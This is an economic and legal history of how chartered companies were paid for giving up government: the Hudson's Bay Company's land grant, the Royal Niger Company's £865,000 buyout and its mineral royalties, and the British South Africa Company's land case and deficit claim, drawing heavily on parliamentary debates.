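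The $96 million is probably too high. Yellowhead takes it from earlier work by Tough and describes it in its notes as "overall net profits", which could include profits from furs and shops. In his 2018 paper, Tough finds £13.2 million of revenue in the Land Department's accounts between 1873 and 1931, or about $64 million at the usual exchange rate. About $37 million was left after expenses. On those figures, the company made less from its land by 1931 than First Nations had received in yearly payments by 2021. This does not make the treaties generous, because the $5 payment has never risen, and the company earned its money from a twentieth of the Fertile Belt and received it up to ninety years sooner, when a dollar bought far more.

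Comparing acres avoids having to adjust for changes in the value of money. By 1913 Canada had surveyed about 3.07 million acres of reserves under the seven treaties, less than half of what the company eventually got. Three of the treaties allowed 160 acres for a family of five, the same area a single settler could claim free as a homestead. The other four allowed 640 acres. Surveyors often arrived years after the signing, when hunger and disease had reduced the number of people they counted. They based the Cowessess reserve in Saskatchewan on a population of 480 in 1882, probably less than half of what it had been when the nation signed in 1874. The company's share depended on land area, so population losses did not reduce it.

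Many First Nations reject the premise of all these comparisons. Treaty elders hold that their ancestors agreed to share the land to the depth of a plough and never sold it. If they are right, $7.375 million is an estimate of what Canada thought it was paying for land that First Nations had not sold.

### Sections 8 and 26

The deed required the company's twentieth to be drawn by lot. This would have been slow across thousands of townships, and in 1872 the Dominion Lands Act replaced the lottery with a fixed pattern.

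Canada divided the prairie into townships six miles square, each containing 36 numbered sections of 640 acres. The company's one-twentieth share came to 1.8 sections per township. In most townships it took all of section 8 and three-quarters of section 26, and in every fifth township it took both in full, which averaged exactly 1.8. Because the section numbers were fixed, the company could no longer wait to see which land was best, and officials could not steer it towards poor land. Where a reserve or national park covered one of its sections, it could claim other land instead.

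The company could not sell a section until Canada had surveyed the township and issued a title, and by 1884 it held title to only 1.65 million acres. It also argued with the Department of the Interior over whether the Fertile Belt's western boundary was the summit of the Rockies, as the company wanted, or the foothills. In 1896 the department accepted the summit, partly because the foothills would have been expensive to survey.

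The fifty-year limit on the company's claims expired in 1920, when much of the belt was still unsurveyed. Tough reports that the company then calculated its full entitlement at 7,080,695 acres, while the department calculated it at 6,449,215. They settled on 6,639,059 acres in December 1924.

### Ninety years of sales

At first there was little demand for the farmland, because the railway from eastern Canada did not fully connect the prairies until 1885 and homesteaders could get free land from the government. The company sold about $100,000 of land between 1872 and 1879, and all but $1,000 of that came from town lots in Winnipeg, on its land around Upper Fort Garry. Speculators then drove the average price of a Winnipeg lot from $702 in December 1880 to more than $8,500 in February 1882, before the market collapsed. Total land sales from about 1872 to 1894 came to £641,722, which was twice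 the cash payment but a small fraction of the £5 million that investors had hoped for in the 1860s.

The company could wait to sell because it had not borrowed to get the land and so paid no interest on it. It usually asked more than the railway companies and sold on credit. A farmer typically paid an eighth of the price down and the rest in seven yearly instalments at 7 per cent interest. Many buyers already had a free homestead and wanted the company's plot next door.

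Immigration rose sharply after 1900. Land prices stayed fairly steady until 1905, then followed. Between May 1905 and September 1906, the company's average price rose from $5.81 to $12.21 an acre. Town land did even better. In the year to March 1913, the company took £372,785 in cash from lots in Edmonton alone, more than Canada had paid for all of Rupert's Land. The land around the posts made up less than 1 per cent of the company's holding but 19.3 per cent of its sales by value.

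From 1905 to 1922 the company paid yearly dividends of 20 to 50 per cent, funded largely by land sales. It still held 2,381,364 acres in 1931, about a third of its grant, and recorded sales until 1961.

The deed had protected the company only from exceptional taxes, so new prairie municipalities taxed its empty land to pay for services such as schools. Between 1873 and 1931, the Land Department paid £4,562,563 in local taxes, four-fifths of its spending. Canada thus recovered part of the value it had given away. After all expenses, the department had a surplus of £7,569,135.

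This surplus was 25 times the cash payment of £300,000. But the cash was due in 1870, and most of the land income came after 1900. A fair comparison has to discount the later money, which means working out what sum in 1870 would have grown into it at a given rate of interest. Suppose that the early sales of £641,722 were all profit and arrived in equal yearly amounts from 1873 to 1894, and that the remaining £6,927,413 arrived in equal amounts from 1895 to 1931. The land income would then have had these values in 1870:

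| Yearly discount rate | Value of land income in 1870 | Multiple of the £300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | £7.57 million | 25 |
| 5 per cent | £1.32 million | 4.4 |
| 7 per cent | £0.77 million | 2.6 |
| 10 per cent | £0.40 million | 1.3 |

Canada had agreed to pay 5 per cent interest if it was late with the £300,000, and the company charged its own customers 7 per cent. Discounting at either rate removes more than four-fifths of the land's apparent value, but the land is still worth more than the cash. It is worth less only if the rate is nearly 12 per cent or higher. The example simplifies by assuming equal yearly amounts. It also leaves out everything the company earned after 1931, and including those earnings would raise the land's value somewhat.

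The example also relies on hindsight. Nobody in 1869 could know that wheat would bring a land boom after 1900, and in 1876 the company was willing to sell its twentieth for £550,000. That price plus the £300,000 makes the whole settlement worth about £850,000 before counting the town lots, close to the £1 million in bonds that Kimberley had wanted in 1868. Canada met most of the company's price with land that was worth little until settlers came, and had to raise only £300,000 in cash.

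### The company without a country

The company stayed in business for more than 150 years after it stopped governing. It opened its first department store in Winnipeg in 1881, and by 1919 it was Canada's third-largest retailer. In the 1920s it entered the oil and gas business through a subsidiary, and Dome Petroleum bought a majority of that subsidiary in 1981.

By the twenty-first century the stores were losing money. In 2022 the company gave its flagship Winnipeg building to the Southern Chiefs' Organization, which represents 34 Anishinaabe and Dakota nations. Appraisers had valued the building at nothing three years earlier, and it needed more than $100 million of work to meet modern standards.

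In March 2025 the company filed for creditor protection, and it announced the liquidation of its stores the same month, according to Sweatman (2026) in *A gift of history*. It owed more than $1 billion, according to Castanet's *Thomson, Weston families win Hudson's Bay charter auction*, and closed every shop. Another chain, Canadian Tire, still sells the company's striped designs, and its winter 2026 collection has 93 pieces, according to Toneguzzi (2026) in *Canadian Tire expands Hudson's Bay Stripes collection with KitchenAid, Owala partnerships*.

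The 1670 charter was among the assets that the company sold to repay its creditors. The Weston family, owners of a grocery fortune, offered $12.5 million for it in July 2025. The Thomson family, whose fortune came from media, said they would open the bidding at $15 million. The two families then bid together and bought it that December for $18 million, as the only bidders. Within a day they had donated it to the Archives of Manitoba, the Manitoba Museum, the Canadian Museum of History and the Royal Ontario Museum, according to Global News' *At 356, the HBC charter is about to get a Manitoba Museum welcome* (2026). Conservators found the five vellum pages in good condition.

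In November 2026 the four institutions announced a public consultation on how people should see and learn about the charter. The consultation begins with Indigenous people, at online gatherings and meetings in Winnipeg, Timmins, Yellowknife, Vancouver and Iqaluit, according to CP24's *Public asked to shape future of Hudson's Bay royal charter* (2026). A national survey will follow, and the Manitoba Museum plans to display the charter in late 2027.

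## Nigeria, 1899–1900: the revocation of the Royal Niger Company's charter

Unlike the Hudson's Bay Company, which could refuse to sell Rupert's Land, the Royal Niger Company could not stop the Crown from revoking its charter. The British government still paid the company £865,000, and critics in the House of Commons questioned the payment through much of July 1899.

### Why London ended company rule

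In the late 1890s Britain and France were competing for territory on the Niger. Hicks Beach, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the Commons on 3 July 1899 that this rivalry was the real justification for ending company rule. According to Hansard, he said relations two years earlier had been more strained than the public realised. The company's frontier officers worked for a trading firm, and he thought they were bound to put its local interests first and might have started "a great and terrible war" if they had been free to deal with the French.

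The government had therefore kept the company out of the dispute and sent its own troops, the West African Frontier Force. This left two authorities in one territory, with imperial officers handling relations with the French and the company handling relations with African rulers. Hicks Beach complained of the waste and the risk of friction. John Dillon, the Irish nationalist member for East Mayo, objected instead that the company paid nothing for the force guarding its frontier.

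Britain and France settled their differences in treaties of June 1898 and March 1899. According to *Europe and Africa*, Lord Salisbury, the Prime Minister and Foreign Secretary, wrote to the Treasury on 15 June 1899 that the government wished to relieve the company of its political powers. Sir George Goldie, the company's governor, had agreed terms by 30 June. Hansard records an MP asking about the talks in April, so they had started well before Salisbury's letter.

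Dillon later read part of the letter to the Commons. In it, Salisbury argued that the Frontier Force, now under imperial officers, needed direct imperial control. He also wrote that the company had kept strictly within its rights but had established a "monopoly of trade". He said this monopoly shut out other firms and caused hardship for African traders, and he cited the rising at Brass as proof of that hardship.

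The people of Brass, in the Niger Delta, lived just outside the company's territory, in a protectorate that the Foreign Office governed. They made their living by taking British goods inland and bringing African produce down to the coast. The company's customs boundary cut them off from their old markets. Archives Hub's *Presscuttings and photographs relating to the Royal Niger Company* describes the dues the company charged them as prohibitive. In 1895 they attacked the company's coastal station at Akassa.

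The British fined Brass £500 and sent Sir John Kirk to hold an inquiry. King Koko of Brass rejected the settlement they offered and went into hiding. The British declared him an outlaw and offered a £200 reward for him, and he killed himself in exile in 1898, according to Africa Is Country's *Who sold Nigeria to the British for £865k in 1899?* (2014).

Africa Is a Country also credits the rising with ending the charter, by turning British opinion against the company. The timing suggests that France mattered more. The government left the charter in place for over four years after the attack on Akassa, but it moved against the company within three months of the last French treaty. The Brass rising gave ministers evidence that the monopoly did harm, and they used it once they had decided to act for other reasons.

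### How the government arrived at £865,000

Hicks Beach asked Parliament for four sums:

| Payment | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| The territory's debt | £300,000 | £250,000 of stock paying 5 per cent, redeemed at a premium of 20 per cent |
| Past spending on government | £300,000 | What the company had spent beyond its customs revenue since 1886, with interest at about 2 per cent |
| Land, minerals and disruption | £150,000 | About 500 square miles of river bank, mineral rights under treaties, and disturbance to the company's business |
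| Plant | £115,000 | Barracks, a court-house, a gaol, a slipway, one steamer, launches, hulks, stores and war material |

The debt came from money the company spent on acquiring treaties before it had a charter. In 1888 the government let it recover this money by charging £12,500 a year to the territory's customs duties, and the company turned that income into £250,000 of stock.

The company seems to have sold little of the stock to outsiders at first. The Radical Henry Labouchere said that shareholders had received stock worth 30 per cent of their holdings. The company's capital was then £443,350, and 30 per cent of that is almost exactly the £133,000 of stock he found in the accounts for 1888. Dillon found another £115,000 on the company's balance sheet a year later. The two amounts make up nearly the whole £250,000, so the money for redeeming the debt went to the company and its shareholders,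 unless they had since sold the stock. Hicks Beach denied that the 30 per cent was a bonus and said the stock repaid what the company had spent before 1886.

The premium was easier to defend. The government could redeem the stock at £120 for every £100, or pay 5 per cent until 1938 and then redeem it at face value. Paying £300,000 at once was cheaper at any borrowing rate below about 4 per cent, and the British government could borrow for less than that.

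Hicks Beach described the second £300,000 as payment for "unexhausted improvements". The phrase came from farming, where a tenant who drained a field and then lost the lease could claim compensation for the benefit to the next occupier. The amount is consistent with the company's known losses, which critics put at £22,000 to £24,000 a year. With interest at 2 per cent, £22,000 a year for twelve years comes to about £295,000.

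The company had privately bought the land, a strip along the Niger between 500 and 2,000 yards wide. Even if the whole £150,000 had been for land, the price would have been about nine shillings an acre. Sydney Buxton, a Liberal, objected that the company had bought its land and minerals out of trading profits, which came to only £70,000 over twelve years after dividends. On his reckoning the government was paying at least twice what the rights had cost, though part of the £150,000 was for disruption to business.

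The government borrowed £820,000 of the total through thirty-year terminable annuities. These paid the lender a fixed sum each year that covered interest and part of the loan, so nothing was left to repay at the end. At an interest rate of between 2¾ and 3 per cent, the annuities would have come to roughly £41,000 a year. Hicks Beach took the other £45,000, for steamers, stores and war material, from that year's revenue.

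He told the Commons that the £865,000 would be a debt on the territory, which would begin repaying it before many years had passed. Under the Bill, though, the territory would repay only out of surplus revenue, and Dillon expected the first surplus "at the end of the next century". The Colonial Office could also spend any surplus on development instead, if the Treasury agreed. When the Liberal Thomas Buchanan tried to remove that exception, Hicks Beach replied that it would be foolish to starve a colony to clear a debt sooner.

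By July 1904 Britain had recovered nothing. Austen Chamberlain, by then Chancellor, explained that Northern Nigeria still spent more on administration than it raised, and that the small receipts from land and mines went into its ordinary revenue. When another member asked for a report on the exact financial result of the purchase, Chamberlain answered that the results were "fairly obvious" (Hansard, 1904).

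### The case against the price

Hicks Beach announced the figures on 3 July before members had any papers to read. They voted by 192 to 103 against adjourning the debate. T. P. O'Connor, the Irish nationalist member for a Liverpool seat, then tried to cut the sum from £865,000 to £600,000. Hicks Beach moved to end the discussion, and the House agreed by 216 to 116. It approved the full sum in principle by 223 to 101.

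The detailed debate took place on 26 July, when Dillon moved to reduce the payment to £400,000. He allowed £300,000 of that for the debt, which left £100,000 for everything else, compared with £565,000 in the Bill. The full debate is in Hansard.

Dillon was roughly right when he said that investors had paid in only about £160,000 in cash. The balance sheet for 1887 showed £133,350 in cash, from 66,675 shares with £2 paid on each. The company had issued another £195,000 of shares in exchange for the assets of rival firms, some of them French, and £115,000 for goodwill. In Hansard's *Second Reading*, the record of an earlier debate that month, O'Connor quoted a newspaper that put the cash at £168,490. A junior minister had told the House, on the company's word, that all the capital had been paid in cash.

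Hicks Beach replied that the shares had bought valuable assets and had removed French traders from the river. That is a reasonable defence of the shares that bought a rival's warehouses, but less so of those that bought goodwill. In any case, the amount of cash the shareholders had put in does not settle what the government should have paid, because the government was not refunding their capital. It does show how well they had done, since the company was to receive more than three pounds for every pound they had put in, and it kept its trade.

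More seriously, Dillon charged that the company had manufactured its losses from governing. Over eleven years, he said, it had lost £300,000 on administration and made half a million pounds from trade. Its trading profit in 1898 was £94,000.

The customs figures support his case. In 1897 the company paid £92,971 in duties on its own imports and exports, while all other traders together paid £232, so it was collecting nearly all its duties from itself. If it had set higher duties, its trading profit would have fallen, its administrative deficit would have shrunk by the same amount, and its shareholders would have been no worse off. The size of the deficit also depended on what the company chose to charge itself for freight, because its steamers cost the administrative account £29,527 in 1898, after a deduction for carrying the company's own goods.

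The company did pay for police and subsidies, and the Foreign Office had received its administrative accounts every year. But the company had considerable control over the size of the deficit it showed, and the government repaid that deficit in full without asking whether the business as a whole had lost money, which it had not. Buxton, who thought the company had done its work well on the whole, also saw a danger that a company expecting the government to buy it out would have little reason to economise, because a larger loss would earn it a larger payment.

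Hicks Beach made matters worse by changing his explanation. On 3 July he had said that the £300,000 repaid past spending. When Buxton asked on 26 July why the country should pay a company for relieving it of a yearly loss, he answered that the company's powers of government had given it a practical monopoly, and that its profits would fall once others could trade freely. That answer treated the £300,000 as compensation for lost profit, but the £150,000 already included something for disruption to business, so on this explanation the company was being paid twice for the same loss.

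Labouchere said that the company's fully paid £10 shares had stood at £10 11s in July 1897 and £15 10s in July 1898, and had since risen to between £19 and £21. At the third reading, recorded in Hansard's *Royal Niger Company Bill*, another member gave similar prices and put the yearly dividend at about £29,600. Hicks Beach dismissed the early prices because the shares had not been traded on the Stock Exchange.

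The rise in the share price is nevertheless close to what the buyout was worth per share. Excluding the debt and the plant, the company was to receive £450,000. If the dividend was paid at the usual 6 per cent, the paid-up capital was about £494,000, which makes the payment a little over £9 for every £10 share. The price had risen by between £8 9s and £10 9s. Investors therefore seem to have treated the payment as almost pure gain, expecting the company to save about as much by giving up government as it would lose in trade. If they were right, the company needed no compensation for lost profit. The evidence is thin, though, because few shares changed hands and trading profits were also rising.

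The company's balance sheet valued all its buildings, land, steamers and equipment in Africa at £113,282, but the government was paying £115,000 for only part of them. Hicks Beach said the company had written down its property too heavily, particularly steamers that were still running, and buying everything new would have cost much more. He had also included war material that the critics had left out. Labouchere suggested that the Public Prosecutor should deal with the directors if they had published false values.

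Two men with experience of the region, Colonel Frederick Lugard and Sir Ralph Moor, had helped settle the prices. But replacement cost is the most a buyer should pay, and the company had little use for a gaol or a court-house once it stopped governing. The company kept its larger steamers, seven or eight of them according to William Allan, the MP for Gateshead. By his count, the government was getting one steamer, four old hulks and some launches and pinnaces for £24,395.

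The charter banned monopoly, so Labouchere argued at second reading that the company had no monopoly in law and could not sell one. On 26 July he argued that it had acquired one in breach of the charter and did not deserve payment for it. Some of its treaties bound chiefs "not to have any intercourse with any strangers or foreigners except through" the company. Hicks Beach had thought these treaties dated from before the charter, but Labouchere found twenty-five signed after 1886, some as late as 1892.

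The government answered on legal grounds. Its lawyers had advised that the company's methods, such as its licences and customs rules, were within the charter, and Hicks Beach said that ministers could not punish a company for using powers they had given it. This is a fair reason not to treat the company as an offender, but not a reason to pay it for losing the advantage, since the same charter allowed the Crown to withdraw those powers at any time.

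Several members doubted that the monopoly would end. The company was keeping its stations and wharves, and Dillon thought a newcomer would get only a swamp. Hicks Beach promised to withhold the money until officials on the spot had checked that the company was keeping nothing beyond what the agreement allowed. He also assured members that the company, not the taxpayer, would have to pay any valid French claim for damages.

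Finally, Dillon predicted that the British South Africa Company would ask for £10 million for its own losses from governing, and said that Parliament could not refuse it what it had given the Niger company. Hicks Beach replied that Parliament would judge each company on its merits, as it had when it voted a quarter of a million pounds for the failed Imperial British East Africa Company. The British South Africa Company did later claim compensation for its deficits.

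The government won all three votes on 26 July. The Commons kept the figure of £865,000 by 143 to 57, approved the clause containing it by 171 to 78, and rejected Dillon's amendment to secure all the company's land and minerals for the Crown by 160 to 89. Buxton thought the price too high but saw no basis for £400,000, and he walked out without voting on Dillon's amendment.

The House of Lords gave the Bill its second reading on 1 August without a vote. Salisbury called the sum a "handsome and sufficient price" and, at Goldie's request, told the peers that the company's main purpose had been political. The Earl of Kimberley, who had bargained for the Hudson's Bay Company in 1868, agreed with him, as Hansard records. The Queen revoked the charter by letters patent dated 28 December 1899, according to The Edinburgh Gazette (1900).

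### Half the royalties for ninety-nine years

Hicks Beach and Goldie had disagreed widely about what the mineral rights were worth. There were reports of silver, tin and antimony, and hopes of gold, but nobody had yet mined there successfully. Goldie at one time valued the rights at £1 million, which Hicks Beach thought unreasonable. They agreed to make the company's payment depend on how much was mined. The Crown would take over the rights and charge a royalty on whatever miners produced in the part of Northern Nigeria between the Niger and a line from Yola to Zinder. The company would receive half of this royalty for 99 years.

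Critics disliked committing a future government to a charge on mining, and some doubted that the company had anything to sell. Labouchere said that none of the treaties he had seen gave up mining rights. Hicks Beach answered that the rights came from treaties with the empires of Sokoto and Gwandu, but admitted that he was no authority on what those treaties meant. Labouchere, who did not believe the minerals were worth twopence, proposed paying the company £500,000 less and letting it keep them.

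Reginald McKenna, a Liberal, noticed that the defined area did not match the treaties. The company had held mineral rights over a much larger region, but those rights had never covered some of the land inside the line. Hicks Beach confirmed this and said that he and Goldie had settled it by bargaining. McKenna replied that the inhabitants were a third party to the matter, and that rights in the extra land presumably belonged to them. No one answered him before the House voted.

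His objection applied to the rest of the settlement too. Hicks Beach and Goldie had agreed it without the African rulers whose treaties the company was handing over. In one standard form of treaty, a chief ceded his whole territory to the company for ever. In return, the company promised not to interfere with local laws, and not to take private property without agreeing a price with the owner. Dillon asked whether Britain meant to enforce only the half of the bargain that suited it.

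Even the two men who made the agreement understood it differently. On 29 June 1899 Goldie wrote to the Treasury that the government must not sell mining concessions for anything except royalties, because a lump-sum sale might leave no royalty to share. The Treasury would not promise this, but on 1 July it agreed that "royalty" would cover any profit the government made from the working of minerals, including from sales and licences.

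This wording led to a dispute in 1902, when the government of Northern Nigeria passed a mining law. The law taxed mining profits, charged a royalty on output and required miners to pay for prospecting licences. The company claimed half of all this revenue. The Colonial Office thought it owed half of the royalty alone, and asked the British government's chief legal advisers for an opinion (Law Officers, *Rights of the Government and the Royal Niger Company as regards minerals*, 1902).

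The lawyers mostly favoured the company. They accepted that a royalty, strictly speaking, was a percentage of the value of the minerals. But they reasoned that a tax on profits would reduce the royalty a mine could afford to pay, so the company was entitled to a share of the tax as well. They found that it was also entitled to half the fees for prospecting licences. The government could not first deduct what it spent on protecting the mines, so Nigeria would bear the expense of keeping order around them, a responsibility Labouchere had asked about in 1899.

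The mineral that paid was tin. In 1920 Lever Brothers, the soap manufacturer, bought the Niger Company, as the trading business was by then called. The right to the royalties later belonged to the United Africa Company, part of the same group, and a company called Nigerian Properties Limited collected the money. Ministers gave Parliament these figures in answers printed in Hansard (1925), Hansard (1942), Hansard (1946) and Hansard (1948):

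| Period | Paid to the company or its successors |
|---|---|
| 1922–23 | £18,543 |
| Six months to September 1923 | £20,133 |
| 1938–39 | £96,388 |
| 1939–40 | £127,294 |
| 1940–41 | £155,998 |
| 1941–42 (revised estimate) | £170,000 |
| 1942–43 (estimate) | £228,000 |
| 1945 (estimate) | £168,400 |
| 1946 | £173,099 |

For a quarter of a century, MPs objected to the payments. In 1925 the Colonial Office minister saw no way to reopen the matter without revoking the agreement. In 1942 Arthur Creech Jones, a Labour member, asked what services the company gave Nigeria in return. Harold Macmillan, answering for the government, explained where the company's right to the payments came from but named no services. The following year another member urged the Colonial Secretary to relieve Nigeria of a "very considerable burden" (Hansard, 1943). In 1946 a Labour Colonial Secretary described the payments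 as "unconditionally guaranteed" from 1 January 1900, though he said he was considering the problem.

In 1948 Creech Jones, by then Colonial Secretary, reported that payments since 1900 had reached about £2,880,000. His department was still considering the matter in March 1949, and a backbencher complained that this had been "going on for a long time" (Hansard, 1949). In January 1950 the Nigerian government bought out the company's right for £1 million, with the approval of the Finance Committee of Nigeria's Legislative Council (Hansard, 1950).

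The agreement still had 49 years to run, and £1 million was less than six years of payments at the 1946 rate. If tin had kept yielding that much until the end of 1998, the remaining payments would have been worth about £3.1 million in 1950, at 5 per cent interest. The company may have accepted so little because it expected the tin to run out. It may also have doubted that Nigeria, which became independent in 1960, would keep paying a British firm under an 1899 agreement once it governed itself. The minister who announced the deal gave no reason for the figure.

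Goldie's valuation of £1 million was more accurate than Labouchere's of twopence. If the £2,880,000 had been paid in equal yearly amounts up to 1946, it would have been worth about £1.1 million in 1900, again discounted at 5 per cent. The true value was lower, because at least two-fifths of the money came in the last nine years.

By sharing the royalty, Hicks Beach avoided paying in advance for minerals that might not exist and moved the cost from Britain to Nigeria. British taxpayers put up the £865,000 and had recovered none of it four years after the revocation. The royalties came out of Nigerian revenue. Including the final £1 million, Nigeria paid at least £3.88 million, more than four times the original price, though the pound bought less by then than it had in 1899.

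## Southern Rhodesia, 1914–1923: how the British South Africa Company came to want to leave

The British South Africa Company had no plans to leave Southern Rhodesia in 1899, when John Dillon warned the Commons that it would one day send in a bill for its losses from governing. Its directors still wanted to govern in April 1918. Two years later they were anxious to stop, chiefly because they had lost a court case about land.

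### What the shareholders thought they owned

By market value, the company ranked fifth among London-listed businesses operating in sub-Saharan Africa. Its shares had risen above £8 in 1895, but by early 1910 they were worth between £1 10s and £2. In 1912 the *Financial Times* wrote that the shareholders might spend some years yet in the "dividendless wilderness".

The board asked shareholders to be patient because of the land the company claimed. *From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy* recounts that in 1913 the chairman, Sir Starr Jameson, answered dissenting shareholders by pointing to the land's value. A correspondent of the *Economist* put the claim at 100 million acres and thought that without it the shareholders' prospects were dismal, even if the Crown renewed the charter.

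The Crown could rewrite the charter's administrative clauses in October 1914, when the charter's first 25 years ended. Jameson told shareholders in February 1913 that the Crown was unlikely to do so, because most settlers disliked the alternatives to company rule. The share price fell sharply over the following months, so many investors evidently doubted him.

The directors also thought that governing protected the company's property, which gave them a reason to accept the yearly deficits. In a secret memorandum of April 1918, the board's executive committee explained that it had long wanted the company to administer the country for as long as possible, so that the company could do business without interference from an unsympathetic government and nobody else could apply a "policy of spoliation" to it.

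### The settlers' challenge

Southern Rhodesia's Legislative Council, set up in 1898, had some nominated members and some elected by the settlers. The land dispute began there in 1902, when members argued that if the company really owned the land and minerals, then as the government it ought to tax itself as a landowner. According to the Privy Council, the company responded by taking land sale proceeds out of its administrative accounts and treating them as commercial income. This fitted its claim to own the land, but it also made its administrative deficit look larger. Because the company kept the accounts, it had some control over the size of the loss, as had happened on the Niger.

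In 1908 the Legislative Council asked the British government to settle the question, but ministers declined. The settlers could not win by passing a law either, because an Order in Council of 1911 stopped the Legislative Council from proceeding with any measure that interfered with the company's land unless the Administrator, a company appointee, agreed.

The company reopened the dispute in 1913 by proposing a scheme to help new settlers acquire farms. The scheme included clauses that would in effect have recognised the company as sole owner of the unalienated land. The elected members protested that the company held the land only as a trustee for the Crown. Some directors wanted to go to court to establish the company's title. Others thought it wiser to conciliate the settlers and avoid provoking the British government. The board was still arguing in January 1914 when the Colonial Office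 announced that it would send the question to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council.

Ministers had changed their minds because the charter's 25-year term was about to end, as the Colonial Office (1914) explained to the government's lawyers. The company accepted the reference but worried that the Crown might claim the land too. The Colonial Office told the lawyers that the government had so far stayed impartial and had never claimed the land for the Crown, but left them free to recommend a firmer stand. Jameson told the press he was glad of the chance to dispose of an "absurd contention" by "a few irresponsible political agitators", though in private the directors were less confident.

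In a resolution on 17 April 1914, the Legislative Council argued that the company had never acquired the unalienated land as private property, that it held any title only as a government, and that the land would pass to the next government when company rule ended. But most of the candidates elected that year supported company rule, and in October the Crown extended the charter for ten years. The company therefore kept governing during the four years the case took.

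### What the judges decided

By the time of the hearing, the Crown was claiming the land after all. So were the company, the elected members and lawyers acting for the African inhabitants. *An Empire Lawsuit*, a newspaper item published shortly beforehand, put the disputed area at about 50 million acres.

The company relied partly on a concession that Lobengula had granted in 1891 to Edward Lippert, a German financier from Johannesburg, and that the company later bought from him. The concession gave Lippert the exclusive right to grant or lease farms, building plots and grazing land. The company argued that Lobengula had given away every power over land that he knew of, which amounted to ownership. The judges held that the concession had allowed Lippert to allot land to other people in Lobengula's name, but gave him no land of his own. The company had also not followed the concession's terms,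 since it made grants in its own name and never paid the yearly fee.

The company also pointed out that it had sold land for years with the Crown's knowledge. The judges replied that it had done so as the Crown's administrator. The charter could not have given the company the land in 1889, because the Crown did not yet own it. They held that the Crown had become the owner after the conquest of 1893. Britain had never proclaimed an annexation, but the judges found that its orders of 1894 and 1898, which set up a government and a system of land grants, were enough to make the Crown the owner.

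The judges agreed with the settlers that the company did not own the land, but rejected their claim that it would pass automatically to the next government. The Crown could dispose of the land as its ministers advised.

The company's one gain from the judgment was a claim to repayment. Lord Sumner, who delivered the judgment, compared the Crown to a landowner who employs an agent to develop an estate for sale. If the agent has to spend its own money, the owner must normally repay it unless the two have agreed otherwise. Nothing in the company's dealings with the Crown ruled out repayment, but the company could not demand cash while it went on governing, because the understanding had been that it would recover its early losses from land sales as more settlers arrived. If the Crown ended company rule, the company would lose that source of repayment, and the Crown would have to pay the outstanding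 balance from later land sales or public funds.

The right covered only necessary and proper spending on government. The judges did not calculate the sum, decide who should pay it or set a date for payment. The Spectator called the judgment "a model of good law and good sense", but Lord Buxton, who later led an inquiry into the colony's future, complained that it left the result very unclear.

### The African claim

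People in Britain paid for a barrister, Leslie Scott, to argue that the land belonged to the Africans who had lived on it before the company or the Crown arrived. Scott said that only legislation or the Africans' own consent could have ended their title, and that neither had occurred. He argued that the company was at most a trustee, and that the land should return to its African owners when company rule ended.

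The judges gave several reasons for rejecting this. They called the evidence "respectable but slender", acknowledged that the war had limited the search for more, and declined to order a further inquiry. They doubted that the Matabele and Mashona of 1918 were the same communities as those of 1893 for the purpose of inheriting property, because so many people had moved. They also ranked societies by how closely their ideas of property resembled English ones, and placed the people of Southern Rhodesia towards the bottom.

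Their last reason made the others unnecessary. If African rights to the land were not private property, the Crown acquired them by conquest. If they were, the Crown had extinguished them when it opened the country to white settlers and set aside reserves for Africans. The further inquiry into land custom in Lobengula's kingdom therefore could not have changed the outcome.

The judges added that African ownership was "fatally inconsistent with white settlement", which had been the purpose of the enterprise and had succeeded. That explains why Britain had ignored the Africans' rights, but does not show that they had none. The court also asked less of the Crown than of the other claimants. The company lost partly because no document conveyed the land to it, but the Crown needed neither a deed nor a proclamation.

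Even the reserves were not secure. The judges noted that the company held them for administrative purposes and could dispose of them in other ways if the Crown agreed. Many Africans lived outside the reserves on unalienated land, where they paid a small rent. According to Hansard's *Southern Rhodesia Native Settlers*, the Colonial Office minister could not tell the Commons how many lived there. Asked whether they had claimed the land, he replied that the 1918 judgment had settled its ownership.

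### Why leaving became the way to be paid

Before July 1918, a director could justify another year of deficits by saying that settlement was making the company's own land more valuable. After the judgment, any rise in the land's value belonged to the Crown. The company could still sell land, but could use the proceeds only to pay for government or recover what it had already spent. Governing would at best return the shareholders' money without a profit, and at worst add to a debt that nobody had to repay until the company left.

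Ministers took the same view of the debt. When an MP asked about repaying the company, Leo Amery, the Colonial Office minister, said that as he understood it, nothing was owed yet (Hansard, *British South Africa Company*).

In the autumn of 1918, several directors wrote to each other that they hoped the company could soon give up its administrative duties. In 1919 the board told shareholders that it did not want to prolong company rule if Rhodesians were ready to govern themselves. By May 1920 the London financial press had concluded that the company was eager to be rid of the burden of governing.

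The company's shares did not fall straight after the judgment, which surprised the directors. Investors had probably expected the company to lose the land, and the company now had a claim on the Crown.

The change had other causes besides the judgment. Some directors had considered selling the company's assets to South Africa as early as 1908, and one of them, Baron d'Erlanger, secretly approached the South African government in 1917. But he was preparing for the judgment at the time, and the memorandum of April 1918 shows that the board still saw an advantage in governing, most of which the judges then took away.

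### How £7.9 million became £4,435,225

The company produced its first estimate of past deficits within two weeks of the judgment. In July 1919 Lord Milner, the Colonial Secretary, appointed a commission of Lord Cave, Lord Chalmers and Sir William Peat to examine the claim. According to Hansard (1919), they had to work out what the Crown would have owed if company rule had ended on 31 March 1918. An MP asked whether they would also consider if the company had been extravagant, and Amery replied by rereading part of their instructions. The company and the government agreed that they would accept the commission's figure and that the company would receive nothing until its rule ended.

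The Spectator (1921) gives the company's claim as £7,886,117, while the Evening Post's *Southern Rhodesia* (1921) gives £7,866,000. The difference is small compared with the interest. Hansard (1920) records that the company asked for 5 per cent on each year's deficit, starting from the middle of the year in which it arose. *Rhodesia*, a chapter of the history *Europe and Africa*, puts the total with interest at about £18 million.

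At first the company's representatives were hopeful. Dougal Malcolm, a director, telegraphed from the hearings in September 1919 that the commission's attitude was "not only fair but exceedingly friendly". But the commissioners then heard from more of the company's opponents. They also looked for land that the company had sold below market value, so that they could deduct the difference from the company's deficit. Selling land cheaply to a settler or a mining promoter would have made that deficit larger than government had really cost. By the end of 1920 the company's shares had fallen to 13s 3d.

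In January 1921 the commission awarded £4,435,225. It had cut the main account by about two-fifths and refused all interest, although the Niger company had received interest of about 2 per cent. Refusing interest reduced the award far more than cutting the account did, because interest made up about £10 million of the £18 million claimed.

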